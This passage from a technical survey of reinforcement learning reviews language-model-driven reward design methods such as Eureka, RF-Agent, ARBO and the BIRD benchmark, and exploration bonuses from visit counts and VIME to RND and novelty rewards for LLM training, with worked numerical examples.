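Q is the child's value, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 and pulled towards the value of its best descendant. N and n count the visits to the parent and the child, v comes from the language model's own rating of the reward, and λ shrinks as the search proceeds. Suppose a parent has ten visits, nine to child A with Q = 1 and one to child B with Q = 0.6. Leaving out v, λ = 0.4 gives A a total of 1.29 and B a total of 1.48, so the search selects B, the less visited child. Once λ has fallen to 0.1, the totals are 1.07 for A and 0.82 for B, so the search selects A.

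At the chosen node, the language model follows one of five instructions: change the reward's structure, change its weights, borrow terms from high-scoring rewards, reason about the sequence of revisions that led to the node, or write a deliberately different reward.

*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides similar work among three prompts: an "Explorer" for adding unfamiliar terms, a "Guardian" for cautiously repairing the best reward, and an "Evolver" for combining rewards. All three draw on a pool of the five best rewards found so far, so good rewards are kept even if a later round goes badly. After an unrestricted first round, the Explorer writes 12 of the 16 candidates in round two and none in round five. On one hand-manipulation task, the Explorer's rewards had a mean score of 4.9 and the Guardian's 18.8, so trying unfamiliar terms means accepting many failed training runs.

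### Separating the terms from their weights

A reward can have the right terms but the wrong weights. In the corridor, a reward of 0.5 per move right kept the agent from finishing, while 0.2 worked. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that language models are poor at correcting weights. Eureka's results got worse during the search on 23% of the tasks in IsaacGym, a fast robot simulator. In three quarters of these cases, the model had changed only the weights. On one task, it kept returning to the same few sets of weights.

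In the URDP system, the language model writes the reward terms and Bayesian optimisation sets their weights. The optimiser fits a statistical model to the scores seen so far. This model predicts a score for every untried set of weights, with a margin of uncertainty, and the optimiser next tries the set with the largest expected improvement.

URDP also screens rewards before training. It samples several rewards and gives each term an uncertainty equal to one minus the share of samples that contain a near-identical term. A term that appears in nine samples out of ten gets an uncertainty of 0.1. The system removes redundant samples and uses the uncertainties to guide the tuning. In the paper's text, unusual rewards get extra tuning, but the pseudocode divides the number of tuning steps by the uncertainty, which would give them fewer.

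Yang and colleagues tested URDP on 35 tasks. To reach its best reward, URDP needed an average of 40 training runs per IsaacGym task, compared with 69 for Eureka. On ManiSkill2, a set of robot-arm tasks, the averages were 32 for URDP and 99 for Eureka. With equal numbers of runs on 20 tasks for a pair of simulated hands, the success rate was 67.5% with URDP's rewards, 46.6% with Eureka's and 45.9% with the human rewards. Results worsened when a language model replaced the numerical optimiser that tunes the weights, even though terms and weights were still handled separately, so the optimiser accounts for some of the improvement.

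CARD saves computation by writing only one reward per round and checking it against trajectories (records of whole runs) stored from earlier rounds. If the reward does not rank the successful trajectories above the failed ones, CARD revises it without training a policy.

### An agent that can read the whole history

These systems all follow a fixed rule for which past results go into the next prompt. *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) measured how much such a rule leaves out by running a tree search like RF-Agent's on seven two-handed tasks. Of the 684 candidates, 77% neither improved on the best reward so far nor appeared in any later prompt, although almost all of them had been given a training run. Their visit counts still affected where the tree grew, but the language model was never shown their code or told why they had failed.

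Their own system, ARBO, puts every candidate's code, score, training curves and error messages in a folder. A language-model agent searches the folder with command-line tools, keeps notes on what it thinks went wrong, and decides what to write next. It cannot alter the records or run the training itself. The only remaining scripted rule makes the agent explore for the first five rounds, then work on the best reward, and explore again after 20 rounds without progress.

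Li and colleagues compared ARBO with five other systems on ten tasks from Bi-DexHands, a suite for two simulated hands, giving each system the same language model and 128 candidates per task. ARBO's best rewards achieved an average success rate of 91.8%. Eureka, the strongest of the other systems, reached 79.2% and the weakest reached 64.0%, while training on the success signal alone gave 1.4%. The paper's headline figure of 29.9% is ARBO's relative improvement over the average of the other five systems, and its relative improvement over Eureka is 16%. ARBO's average after 64 candidates was higher than any other system's after 128.

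ARBO's advantage depended on the task. In a power-grid simulation that lasts four weeks, its reward completed the most scenarios, and most rivals' rewards completed none. In traffic-signal control, where the agent gets feedback on delays at every step, all the methods performed about equally. This makes sense if the benefit comes from diagnosing failures, since a score of zero doesn't show why a reward failed. Removing the records also hurt performance more than removing the agent's notes. Each candidate had one training run, and the reported figure is the best score seen during the search, so luck inflates every method's result to some extent.

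### Training the model that writes the rewards

*Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes DERL, a system that trains the proposer, a language model with half a billion parameters, to write better rewards. In the other systems, the language model's parameters stay fixed, and whatever it learns from a search has to fit in the prompt. The policies in the DERL experiments are also language models, which learn to solve maths problems or act in text-based simulations.

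DERL's proposer combines checks that people have written in advance. For a household simulation, g₁ records success, and g₂, g₃ and g₄ score the agent's steps in the first, middle and last third of the run. One possible reward is g₁ + g₂g₃/2 − g₄/3. DERL trains a policy with each formula and then scores that policy on a validation test. If four formulas lead to scores of 70, 74, 76 and 80, DERL subtracts the mean, 75, and divides by the standard deviation, about 3.6, which gives −1.4, −0.3, 0.3 and 1.4. A policy-gradient update then makes the formulas with positive values more likely and the others less likely. DERL therefore uses a gradient to improve the reward, as the earlier bi-level methods did, but it computes that gradient only for the proposer's parameters and does not differentiate through the policy's training.

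On types of household task absent from training, a single DERL reward led to 65.0% success, and a version that chooses a new reward for each stage of training led to 76.4%. The best hand-designed reward led to 56.3%, and the success signal alone led to 29.7%. The gains in mathematics were much smaller, probably because checking the final answer is already a good reward. Accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 59.1% to 60.5% with one reward and to 60.9% with staged rewards.

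The most informative test compares proposers that use the same checks and number of trials on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The trained proposer's reward led to 79.2% accuracy, compared with 77.2% for GPT-4o prompted with the previous rewards and their scores, 76.5% for random search and 75.8% for the plain correctness reward. Training the proposer therefore accounted for more of the gain than search alone. But this is only one benchmark, and GPT-4o is an old model, so a current one might narrow or close the gap.

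### Each method wins its own comparison

The papers' results differ much more for the older methods than for their own. In the table, IsaacGym scores are scaled so that training on the task's own metric scores 0 and training on the human reward scores 1. Bi-DexHands scores are success rates.

| Comparison by | Tasks | Language model | Candidates per search | Average scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
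| *RF-Agent* | 7 in IsaacGym | GPT-4o | 80 | RF-Agent 2.68, REvolve 2.03, Eureka 2.00 |
| Chang and colleagues | 6 in IsaacGym | Qwen3-Max | 80 | R2E 2.49, RF-Agent 2.15, REvolve 1.85, Eureka 1.46 |
| Li and colleagues | 10 in Bi-DexHands | MiniMax-M2.7 | 128 | ARBO 0.92, Eureka 0.79, RF-Agent 0.71, REvolve 0.66 |

RF-Agent does better than Eureka in the top two rows and worse in the third. The choice of language model matters more than the choice of search method. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, RF-Agent scored 1.70 and Eureka 0.63. Switching to GPT-4o raised Eureka's score by 1.37, more than the gap between the two methods with either model.

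The IsaacGym averages also exaggerate the differences because of a single task, opening a cabinet. In RF-Agent's results, the human reward scored 0.11 on this task, and the task metric scored 0.04 when used as the reward. The scale treats that gap of 0.07 as one unit, so RF-Agent's score of 0.79 counts as almost 11 times human performance. This task makes up more than half of RF-Agent's total. Leaving it out keeps the methods in the same order, but the leads become modest. The averages are then about 1.34 for RF-Agent and 1.19 for Eureka in RF-Agent's results, and 1.36 for R2E, 1.26 for RF-Agent and 1.13 for Eureka in Chang and colleagues' results.

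### The BIRD benchmark

BIRD is designed to hold everything constant except the search method. It implements 14 published methods as settings of one program, so methods with the same selection rule use the same code for it. The main experiment compares six: Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent, CARD, RDA and R*, which extends Eureka by refitting the numbers in each reward. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Each search had five rounds of eight candidates, or 40 trained policies, except that CARD trained four.

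The 21 tasks cover robot-arm manipulation (ten tasks from Meta-World), simple movement and balance (five from MuJoCo), physical care of a person (four from Assistax) and humanoid movement (two from HumanoidBench). The researchers ran ten searches for each method on each Meta-World and MuJoCo task, and five on each Assistax and HumanoidBench task. They tested CARD only on Meta-World and MuJoCo.

The automatic version of REvolve was the strongest method on every suite except HumanoidBench, where RDA, which ranks policies by a vision-language model's rating of images, did best. No other method consistently beat another. CARD used about a tenth of the others' practice steps and did worse, though by less than the difference in steps would suggest.

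A second experiment tested 30 individual design choices by switching each one on in Eureka, RDA and CARD wherever it applied, across nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- judging a reward by the point in training where the policy earned most under that reward, instead of by the final policy
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- ranking rewards by task success
- including the last four turns of the conversation in the prompt.

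The 26 ideas without a clear benefit include several that are central to existing systems, such as Eureka's feedback on individual reward terms, REvolve's islands and RF-Agent's step of writing a plan before the code. They may still help, because effects varied a lot between tasks and nine tasks are too few to detect a small average gain. The four successes also call for some caution, since 30 tests at the 95% level would produce nearly one false gain on average.

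The researchers then tested how well simple choices work in combination. Starting from RDA, they tried 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks that the published methods had not solved. The resulting recipe, ERA-U, adds five things to RDA: a written plan before the code, the checkpoint rule from the list above, finer and repeated ratings from the vision-language judge, state values given to the judge alongside the images, and a rule that keeps the current best reward until another beats it. ERA-U never uses the benchmark's score. A second recipe, ERA-S, is identical except that it ranks candidates by the benchmark's reward or success signal.

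ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second across all 21 tasks, based on pairwise wins between searches. ERA-S was clearly ahead of REvolve, and ERA-U was clearly ahead of RDA. Both kept their places when the researchers excluded every task used in development. The written plan had shown no clear benefit when tested alone, so the recipes' success owes more to trying combinations than to combining parts that had each been shown to help.

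### Why extra rounds bring little

BIRD's searches gained less and less from later rounds. The researchers say this is because most reward programs are weighted sums and most revisions only adjust the weights, which matches what Yang and colleagues saw in Eureka.

They also tested different ways of dividing a fixed number of candidates among rounds. With 16 candidates, Eureka could write all of them in one round, refine a single reward 16 times, or do something in between. The arrangement made no difference on seven of ten Meta-World tasks. On three harder ones (opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object), a single round did worst. With 80 candidates, one round of 80 did about as well as five rounds of 16, so feedback between rounds gave no measurable improvement over a large first batch.

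Probability explains much of this. If one program in ten is good enough to solve a task, a batch of 16 contains at least one such program 81% of the time, and a batch of 40 does so 98.5% of the time, so further rounds can add little. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, also found that results varied widely between candidates. The average candidate failed, and they needed several searches to find the good ones.

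Chang and colleagues report larger gains from extra rounds. On a two-handed pen task, R2E's success rate rose from 39% after one round to 90% after five. That comparison is largely unfair because five rounds also meant five times as many candidates, but extra rounds still helped in the paper's fairer comparisons, where the numbers of candidates were closer. Twenty candidates over five rounds reached 60%, against 39% for 16 candidates in one round, and 40 candidates over five rounds reached 75%, against 65% for 48 over three. Together with the results on BIRD's three harder tasks, this suggests that feedback helps while good rewards are rare, and loses its value once the first batch is likely to contain one.

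Better language models more often write a good reward program on the first attempt, and may also make screening unnecessary. While developing ERA-U, the BIRD researchers added a check that each candidate reward scored an expert policy higher than a random one. The check rejected none of about 600 candidates, and they removed it.

### How far to trust the published gains

The advantages that earlier papers claimed mostly did not carry over to BIRD's tests. For example, RF-Agent had been reported to outperform Eureka, but BIRD found no consistent difference between them. These results are a reason to discount the gains reported for ARBO, URDP, R2E and DERL, although BIRD did not test those methods.

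The reported gains should not be discounted entirely. BIRD cut RF-Agent's search from 11 rounds to five and REvolve's islands from 13 to three, and a tree search has little history to use after only five rounds. BIRD also included no tasks from IsaacGym or Bi-DexHands, although the papers on RF-Agent, URDP, R2E and ARBO all report gains on one or both. Its language model was much stronger than GPT-4o-mini, which leaves less for a clever search to fix.

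ARBO's result looks most credible for hard tasks with a large budget, because its lead was largest where most first attempts failed. There is no good reason to expect it to keep its lead of almost 13 percentage points over Eureka on easier tasks. BIRD's finding that four turns of history help is weak support for the idea behind ARBO. A comparison with ERA-S on Bi-DexHands, with several searches per task, would be much more informative than another comparison with the original Eureka.

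### What a search costs and where it works best

Training takes up most of the search time. On Li and colleagues' machine, with four consumer graphics cards, training with one Bi-DexHands candidate took an hour on average and more than two hours on the slowest task. A search of 128 candidates therefore takes around 130 hours of training per task, or less if several run in parallel. In BIRD, a search on a HumanoidBench task took about 24 hours on an Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip. ORSO, another system, shortens the search by concentrating training on the more promising candidates.

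The language model accounts for a smaller share of the computation, but the amount varies widely between methods. In Li and colleagues' tests, Eureka used about 3,900 input tokens (word fragments) per candidate, and ARBO used about 177,000. ARBO also needs a capable model, and it achieved almost nothing with one that lacked reasoning training.

This kind of search favours tasks with a fast simulator. Ma and colleagues used one that speeds up training by up to a thousandfold, and 400 training runs on a physical robot would be infeasible. DrEureka therefore searches in simulation, then prepares the policy for a real robot.

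The search also needs a clear score to rank candidates. A misleading score will steer it towards the wrong behaviour, as BIRD's human ratings of high-scoring policies confirmed. The reward program must also have access to the quantities that matter. A reward for holding a cup upright is easy to write if the simulator exposes the cup's angle, and much harder if the only input is a camera image.

Finally, the choice of reward has to affect how well the learner performs. BIRD uses a modest learning algorithm on Meta-World because a stronger one solves several of the tasks under almost any reasonable reward. This is again Sorg's point about limited agents, that a better learner has less to gain from a redesigned reward.

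## Reward design as exploration: paying the agent to find out what it does not know

Optimisation methods compare task scores, so they only work when those scores differ. In the long corridor where every wrong move sends the agent back to cell 0, every policy scores 0 until an agent first reaches the goal. Before then, neither a gradient nor a search over reward programs can tell a good reward from a bad one.

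The task reward in this corridor is correct, and the agent lacks only experience of the place where the reward is. A designer could add a reward for progress, but that requires knowing roughly where the goal is and which route leads there. A wrong guess would train the agent to go the wrong way. A reward for new information requires no such knowledge. It also shrinks as the agent learns, so the task reward gradually takes over, although the information reward can change which policy is best while it lasts. Lopes and Montesano (2014), in *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, make a similar case for any learner that chooses its own data, because it can skip observations that could not change its current hypothesis.

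### Counting visits

The simplest exploration bonus depends on n(s), the number of times the agent has visited state s:

bonus(s) = β / √n(s)

Here β sets the size of the bonus. With β = 0.1, the bonus is 0.1 on the first visit to a state, 0.05 on the fourth and 0.01 on the hundredth. The formula uses a square root because the average of n noisy observations has a typical error proportional to 1/√n, so the bonus tracks how wrong the agent's estimates for that state could still be. The bonus also discourages the kind of pacing that ruined the reward of 0.5 per move right. After 10,000 visits to each of two cells, an agent that paces between them receives only 0.001 per move.

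Counting works only if states recur. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a simulated walker whose state and action together consist of 26 numbers. Dividing each number's range into just ten bins would require a table with 10²⁶ entries, almost all of which would stay at zero.

Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016), in *#Exploration*, made counting practical by grouping similar states. Their main method, SimHash, turns each state into a short string of bits:

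code(s) = sign(A · g(s))

In this formula, g(s) is a list of numbers that describes the state, and A is a fixed matrix of random numbers. Each row of A produces one bit, which records which side of a random plane the state lies on. The method counts the resulting codes instead of states, so similar states tend to share a count.

The number of bits determines how finely the method distinguishes states. If the descriptions of two states point 9 degrees apart, each bit differs with probability 9/180, or 5%. The states then share a code 44% of the time with 16 bits, but only 4% with 64. The method therefore needs enough bits to tell new states from familiar ones, but not so many that it treats every state as new.

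Tang and colleagues tested SimHash on four simulated control tasks with sparse rewards, such as driving an underpowered car out of a valley. TRPO, a standard learning algorithm, failed on all four when it explored by adding random noise to its actions. With the SimHash bonus it reached the goal in all of them. The results on Atari games, after 50 million steps of training, were less uniform:

| Bonus added to TRPO | Freeway | Frostbite | Gravitar | Montezuma's Revenge | Solaris | Venture |
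|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 | 2,869 | 486 | 0 | 2,758 | 121 |
| SimHash on raw pixels | 31.6 | 4,683 | 468 | 0 | 2,897 | 263 |
| SimHash on hand-designed image features | 28.4 | 3,150 | 604 | 238 | 1,201 | 616 |
| SimHash on learned image features | 33.5 | 5,214 | 482 | 75 | 4,467 | 445 |

No version scored best on every game, and the hand-designed features more than halved the score on Solaris. The choice of features matters because the bonus rewards any difference the code detects, whether or not it is relevant to the game. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must complete a long, exact sequence of moves before scoring, counting raw pixels achieved nothing.

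An earlier method scored 3,439 on that game, though with a different learning algorithm. It used pseudo-counts, which are calculated from a model that predicts how likely each screen is. If the model gives a screen a probability of 0.100 before being updated on it and 0.122 afterwards, the screen's pseudo-count is 4, because the frequency of a screen counted 4 times in 40 would rise by the same amount if the next screen matched it, making 5 in 41.

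Tang and colleagues point out a weakness in both methods. Classical counting algorithms replan after every step, so a bonus in an unvisited state attracts the agent immediately. Modern learners discover a bonus only after they reach the new state, so they still depend on random actions to get there the first time.

### Paying for information

A count treats all unfamiliar states alike, although some teach the agent more than others. VIME (variational information maximizing exploration), the method of Houthooft and colleagues, rewards the agent for how much an observation changes its beliefs about the way the environment works:

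new reward = r(s, a) + η · KL(belief after ‖ belief before)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the sum of p_after · log₂(p_after / p_before) over all hypotheses. Suppose the agent thinks a door in the corridor is equally likely to be locked or unlocked. If trying the door makes the agent certain, it gains 1 bit. If the attempt only raises the probability of "unlocked" to 90%, it gains 0.53 bits. Once the agent is certain, it gains nothing by trying the door again.

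In VIME, each hypothesis is a possible set of weights for a neural network that predicts the next state. VIME stores a mean and a margin of uncertainty for each weight. Updating these beliefs exactly would be infeasible, so VIME estimates the change with a single approximate step.

Houthooft and colleagues tested VIME on three control tasks that gave a reward of 1 only for success, with ten runs per method. Random noise almost never led to the goal, and a bonus based on raw prediction error also did poorly, while VIME reached the goal in most cases. A wide range of values for η worked, but very high values made the agent neglect the task in order to explore.

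SimHash is much simpler than VIME, and in the tests by Tang and colleagues it did about as well on the car task, worse on a running task and better on a swimming task. Part of the reason may be that VIME's estimates of uncertainty are rough. *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017), a paper on Bayesian neural networks, supports this by reporting that a better model of uncertainty, with everything else unchanged, made exploration considerably more efficient on all three tasks tested.

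### Prediction error and random network distillation

A cheaper bonus is the error of a model that predicts what will happen next:

bonus = ‖predicted next state − actual next state‖²

The prediction error is usually large where the agent has little experience. The best-known version, which Pathak and colleagues published in 2017 and called curiosity, predicts learned features of the next observation instead of its pixels. The features come from a network that infers the agent's action from two successive observations, so they tend to omit things the agent's actions do not affect.

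Random network distillation (RND), which Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, does not predict the future at all. It uses two networks. The target network, f*, has random weights that never change, so it assigns each state an arbitrary but fixed code. The predictor, f, learns to reproduce the codes of the states that the agent visits:

bonus(s) = ‖f(s) − f*(s)‖²

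The prediction error in random network distillation (RND) falls as the agent revisits a state, much as a count bonus does, but RND needs no table of visit counts and no model of the environment. On Montezuma's Revenge, RND was the first method to beat average human performance without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. It occasionally completed the first level.

Some of this progress came from better learning algorithms. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) tested several bonuses with the same strong learner, Rainbow. On Montezuma's Revenge, all the bonuses consistently reached 2,500 points, and each did better than its original paper reported. The older pseudo-counts matched the newer bonuses and reached 5,000 points. The comparison may understate RND's performance, because it left out other techniques that contributed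 to the score in the RND paper.

Atari has since become less useful for testing exploration. In 2020, Agent57, a DeepMind system that used novelty bonuses, beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual benchmark. This did not show how well the bonuses work outside Atari. *HAC Explore* (2021), a paper on hierarchical learning, noted that nobody had yet shown that RND helps agents explore over long distances when actions are continuous, as they are for most robots.

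### The noisy TV

Prediction error stays high either because the agent has not yet learned to predict something or because it is impossible to predict. The usual example is a television showing random static, which an agent with a prediction-error bonus may watch forever.

The same thing can happen in the corridor if cell 0 contains a screen that shows a new coin flip, 1 or 0, on every step the agent stays there. The best possible prediction is 0.5, so the squared error is always 0.25. With γ = 0.9 and a bonus weight of 1, staying in front of the screen is worth 0.25 / (1 − 0.9) = 2.5, compared with 0.729 for walking to the goal. The agent leaves only if the bonus weight is below about 0.29. With γ = 0.99, the limit is about 0.04.

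*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proves that the problem extends well beyond prediction error. Its example is a machine with an alarm that may ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice. It can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but switches off a display, or it can keep the display, which shows random digits and colours generated by a rule the agent already knows.

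Every policy that maximises a count-based bonus over 64 or more steps skips the inspection, because the display spreads the agent's observations over more categories, which keeps each count low. A reward for surprising observations has the same effect at every discount factor below 1. So does a reward for empowerment, which measures how much the agent's actions influence what it will observe.

Information gain leads to the right choice here, because the agent learns nothing from repeated flips of a coin it already knows to be fair. Viteri and colleagues also proved more generally that total information gain always ranks policy A above policy B if A provides strictly more information. Their result assumes finitely many possible environments, each of which the agent initially considers possible. By contrast, two other measures of how far beliefs move rank learning three facts one at a time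 above learning those three and a fourth all at once.

These proofs concern perfect maximisers that update their beliefs exactly. The guarantee does not extend to VIME, because its beliefs are approximate and a poor model can keep changing in response to noise. Other remedies are also partial. Curiosity's learned features can filter out a television that the agent cannot affect, but not one it can change with a remote control. RND does not have to predict a random event, since its target code is fixed for each image, but its predictor still receives a stream of new images if the static never repeats.

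### Bonuses that fade too soon or never

A novelty bonus based on the agent's whole history can run out before the agent finds the goal. For example, an agent might explore halfway along one branch of a maze, then spend a long time in another. When it returns, the first half of the original branch yields almost no bonus, and the agent may have forgotten the route to the unexplored part. Visit counts kept over the agent's lifetime are also of little use when the environment generates a new maze for every episode.

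*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) studies two bonuses that depend on novelty within the current episode. One of them, E3B, describes each observation by a list of features, φ, and pays

bonus = φᵀ C⁻¹ φ, where C = λI + the sum of φφᵀ over earlier observations in the episode.

The matrix C records which directions in feature space the agent has already covered. If every cell of a corridor has its own feature and λ = 1, the formula reduces to 1 / (1 + n), where n is the number of earlier visits to the cell in that episode. An unvisited cell gives a bonus of 1, and a cell visited three times gives 0.25. When features overlap, visiting one state also lowers the bonus for similar states. The other bonus, NovelD, rewards the agent for moving from a more familiar state to a less familiar one, but only on its first visit to the less familiar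 state in that episode. RND measures the familiarity.

NovelD's bonus still fades over training, because RND measures familiarity over the agent's whole lifetime and only the first-visit rule resets each episode. E3B's bonus resets every episode, so it doesn't fade over training. An agent trained with E3B is still rewarded for exploring the maze after it has mastered the task, which can delay it in reaching the goal. VIME has a milder form of this problem, because it divides each bonus by a recent median, so a typical step still receives about η even when the agent is learning very little. Houthooft and colleagues argue that this does no harm because all steps receive nearly the same bonus once the model is fully trained, but an equal bonus for every step still favours long episodes over short ones.

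### Combining a bonus with a learned reward

An exploration bonus works before the first success but does not use what the agent learns from succeeding. A learned reward has the opposite strengths. Devidze combines them in a method called ExploRS, whose reward has three parts:

reward = task reward + R_φ(s, a) + λ / √(c + n(s))

R_φ is the learned part, and the constant c limits the bonus for an unvisited state. Training alternates between updating the policy with this reward and updating the reward. The reward update raises R_φ for actions that earned a better task return than the policy's average in that state and lowers it for worse ones. This update needs only records of the agent's behaviour, so, unlike the method of Zheng and colleagues, it also works with Q-learning.

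Devidze analysed a chain of cells with a reward only at the right-hand end and a long dead end to the left. For 20 cells on the right and 40 on the left, the formulas give the following numbers of steps to learn the best policy:

| Added to the task reward | Steps |
|---|---|
| Nothing | at least 524,288 |
| Learned reward only | at least 524,288 |
| Exploration bonus only | 1,240 |
| Both | at most 62 |

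The top two figures depend on the simplified learner in the proof. An agent that moved at random in this chain, restarting whenever it left by the wrong end, would reach the goal after about 1,300 moves on average. The theorem is therefore better evidence of what each of the two parts contributes than of how large the benefit is.

The experiments used a chain, a grid with four rooms, and a line on which the agent had to pick the correct one of ten keys before going to the goal. Each task also had a version with a distractor, which gave a reward of 0.01 for the wrong behaviour, compared with 1 for success. Averaged over 20 or 30 runs, ExploRS learned better than either of its parts alone in every task and version. On the line with distractors, three methods that learned a reward without an exploration bonus did worse than the plain task reward. Those agents probably found the distractor's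 reward first, and the learned reward then reinforced the wrong behaviour.

Devidze acknowledges that these environments are small. The distractors gave a fixed reward, so the results are better evidence about escaping a poor solution than about ignoring random noise.

### Directing exploration towards the task

Most bonuses pay for all novelty, including novelty that has nothing to do with the goal. RUNE (reward uncertainty for exploration), the method in the survey by Ibrahim and colleagues that pays for disagreement among reward models trained on human judgments, looks only for information about what people want. The agent receives

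reward = average of the models' rewards + β · their standard deviation.

If three models score a state 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation, which determines the bonus, is 0.24. If all three score it 0.5, the average is the same but there is no bonus. The agent therefore seeks out behaviour that the existing judgments leave unclear, and people can then judge it. The bonus disappears as the models come to agree. But models with the same training data can make the same mistake, and RUNE then gives the agent no bonus for investigating it.

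Language models offer another way to separate useful novelty from the rest. ELLM, a 2023 method, uses a language model to generate sensible goals from a description of the agent's situation, and gives the agent a bonus for achieving them. Motif, from the same year, trains a reward model on a language model's preferences between pairs of event descriptions from the game NetHack. An agent that maximised only this reward got a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. Both methods depend on the language model's general knowledge, so they should help most in settings that resemble what people have written about.

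On a physical robot, undirected novelty can be dangerous as well as wasteful, since a first fall down a staircase is as new as a first climb. The SimHash and VIME results all come from simulators, where a fall does no damage. Lopes and Montesano include the energy and time spent acting in their definition of good exploration. A designer could subtract expected damage in the same way, but would need to know in advance which states are harmful. A novelty bonus is attractive largely because it requires so little of this knowledge.

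### Novelty bonuses for language models

Much of the work on bonuses in 2025 and 2026 concerns language models that learn to solve problems with checkable answers. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, a program marks them right or wrong, and training makes the correct ones more likely. GRPO, a common algorithm for this, calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The advantage determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the answer. DAPO refines GRPO. Researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, because training can raise the accuracy of single attempts while reducing the variety of solutions.

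Counting visits is difficult here because a long answer almost never recurs word for word. *CDE* (2025) describes applying SimHash to numerical summaries of whole answers. The summaries did not distinguish different lines of reasoning well enough, so CDE instead uses signals from the model itself.

*Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces MERCI, a method for estimating how many times a state has occurred. Each time a state occurs, MERCI assigns it a new random list of +1s and −1s and trains a network to predict the list. The best prediction is the average of all the state's lists so far. After one occurrence, every entry in that average is +1 or −1, so its mean square is 1. As more lists are averaged, the random signs partly cancel, and after n occurrences the mean square is about 1/n. The count can therefore be estimated from the network's output. Because the network generalises,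 a new state that resembles familiar ones also gets a high count.

MERCI keeps only the strongest bonuses in each answer, discards isolated spikes and removes irrelevant text, such as unnecessary code. It then caps how far the bonus can change an answer's advantage. The gains were modest but fairly consistent. With a seven-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.5% to 42.2% under GRPO and from 42.2% to 44.9% under DAPO. Average pass@k rose by about two points in both cases. Some individual differences are tiny. Under DAPO, pass@256 on the 2025 AIME rose from 56.7% to 60.0%, a difference of one problem out of the competition's 30.

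Training can greatly reduce the variety of a model's answers. On Spider, a database-query benchmark, GRPO lowered the original model's pass@16 from 94.6% to 82.9%. Adding MERCI's bonus raised it only to 85.6%, recovering less than a quarter of the loss.

*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) applies the same kind of formula as E3B to the model's hidden states (the internal numbers it computes while writing), which avoids training an extra network. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (November 2026), which covers tasks without checkable answers, includes this exploration bonus as an option with a weight of 0.1.

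Language models have a version of the noisy TV too. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that a model can raise some novelty scores by writing incoherent text. *ExTra* (2026) therefore gives the bonus only to correct answers. It also adds the bonus after GRPO has computed the advantages, because adding it earlier can reduce the advantages of other correct answers. In a group of two right and two wrong answers, the advantages without a bonus are 1, 1, −1 and −1. If one correct answer gets an extra reward of 1 before the calculation, they become 1.51, 0.30, −0.90 and −0.90.

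Because of these safeguards, neither ExTra nor MERCI gives a bonus when every answer in a group is wrong. ExTra withholds it explicitly, while MERCI caps it at a percentage of the advantage, which is 0 for every answer in such a group. The bonuses therefore preserve variety among solutions to problems that the model sometimes solves, but do not directly help it find a first solution. In Montezuma's Revenge, by contrast, bonuses helped the agent find its first rewards. ExTra uses a separate mechanism for problems on which the whole group fails.

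A bonus may also be unnecessary if the model already tries enough approaches. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) gave a search agent extra reward for retrieving a set of passages that no other attempt in the batch had found. This bonus expanded the range of problems the agent could solve by less than the plain task reward did. The original model already produced 40 to 45 different sequences of searches per problem, which left little for a bonus to add. But the result is weak evidence, because a hardware conflict stopped the bonus run after 700 of its 1,000 steps.

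### Separating the explorer from the final model

Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) found in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* that a stronger bonus harmed the model. They applied RND to a language model's hidden states and added the result to DAPO's reward for correct answers. The model's wording became more varied, but its accuracy in mathematics was lower than with DAPO alone. It also did worse on tests of general knowledge and other abilities than it had before training. A reward for mathematics does not measure such damage, because the model can forget unrelated facts and still get the answers right.

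They train two models, an explorer and a student. The explorer learns with the novelty bonus, and a filter keeps only its correct solutions that are short enough and free of repetitive loops. The student learns from the shortest remaining solution to each problem, then trains with the ordinary reward for correctness. The next round starts from the student, which has learned from the explorer's useful discoveries without inheriting its damage.

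With the same number of reinforcement learning updates, this method beat DAPO on all three small models tested, which had 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. It still did better when DAPO trained for four times as many steps. Replacing RND with either of two other novelty bonuses lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points, and the method still beat DAPO, so the separation appears to matter more than the choice of bonus. The filter and the student's own training also matter, since removing either one brought the score on the 2024 AIME slightly below DAPO's.

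## Exploration among candidate rewards while the agent trains

A novelty bonus helps when the agent has not yet found the states that matter. It does not tell a designer with 16 candidate reward programs which one will train the best agent. The designer can find out only by training agents under the candidates and comparing their results on the task. Here, a procedure explores the set of rewards by choosing which candidate gets the next stretch of training.

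Eureka gives every candidate a full training run, so in a batch of 16 it discards 15 trained policies. Successive halving would reduce this waste, and *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as repeatedly dropping the worse half of the candidates and doubling the resources for the rest. If 16 candidates train for one hour, the best eight continue to two hours, the best four to four hours and so on until one reaches 16 hours, the whole batch takes 48 hours of training. Training all 16 candidates for 16 hours each would take 256 hours.

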